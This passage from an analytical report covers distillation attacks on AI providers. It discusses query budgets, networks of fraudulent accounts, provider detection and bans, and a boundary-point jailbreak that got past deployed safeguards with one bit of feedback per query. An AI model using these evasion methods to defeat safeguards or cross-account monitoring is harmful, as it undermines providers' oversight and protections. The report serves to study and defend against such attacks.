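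They also suggest setting Q to at least the number of tries an honest customer needs, since customers who receive a wrong answer ask again. If the altered teacher is right 70% of the time and its tries are independent, a correct answer takes 1/0.7, or about 1.4, queries on average. The more the defence spoils the answers, the more queries this rule gives the attacker. At the stronger settings, this budget allowed a nearly complete recovery, although Libon and colleagues estimated the recovery from the budgets they had tested instead of measuring it directly.

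A provider that relies on this defence cannot easily make up for its weakness with a strict query limit, because the limit would also stop customers from correcting the errors that the defence causes. The experiment covers one defence, small models and problems with known answers. On open-ended tasks, an attacker would find it harder to tell which questions to ask again.

### Limits on accounts and networks of accounts

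Libon and colleagues say the query budget in practice depends on the attacker's money, the provider's quotas, rate limits and monitoring, and the attacker's ability to get around these controls, for example by opening more accounts.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could also reach. A per-account cap low enough to prevent the copying would therefore have affected such customers too.

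Resellers of access ran many of these accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The company therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of variations on one prompt. These prompts may differ in wording and each look harmless, unlike the near-identical pictures that Blacklight looks for.

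OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes a similar attempt to extract the reasoning that its models keep hidden from users. The earliest activity the company found dated from the first week of July. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 accounts were involved. OpenAI linked part of the activity to Moonshot, but Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

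OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a combination of model training, safeguards on individual requests, detection of coordinated campaigns, and enforcement. Citing it, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI has banned thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a week, often closing a whole network at a time. These figures show how much effort OpenAI makes but not how well it works, since many bans could mean either that attackers are losing access or that they can easily replace accounts.

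Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) gives a more useful measure, the amount of data that copiers obtain. Early evidence suggested that new methods had reduced this amount by around 90% to 99%. If the cost of each attempt stays the same, collecting the old amount would take 10 to 100 times as many attempts. This is the best published sign that a provider can restrict queries on a large scale, though it comes from the provider and covers only the first months, before attackers had much time to adapt.

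Defences that work against copying do not necessarily work against jailbreaks, which may need so few queries that one account is enough. Long automated searches are easier to notice. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, found that an attacker can get past deployed safeguards with one bit of feedback per query, but the attack took hundreds of thousands of queries and, in OpenAI's case, was run from accounts exempt from bans. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that defences that examine one interaction at a time are not enough and recommends monitoring traffic for suspicious patterns across interactions.

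Davies reports that models with downloadable parameters, which no provider can monitor, are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed systems. Closed systems often have additional filters, so the factor of 15 does not measure the effect of query limits alone.
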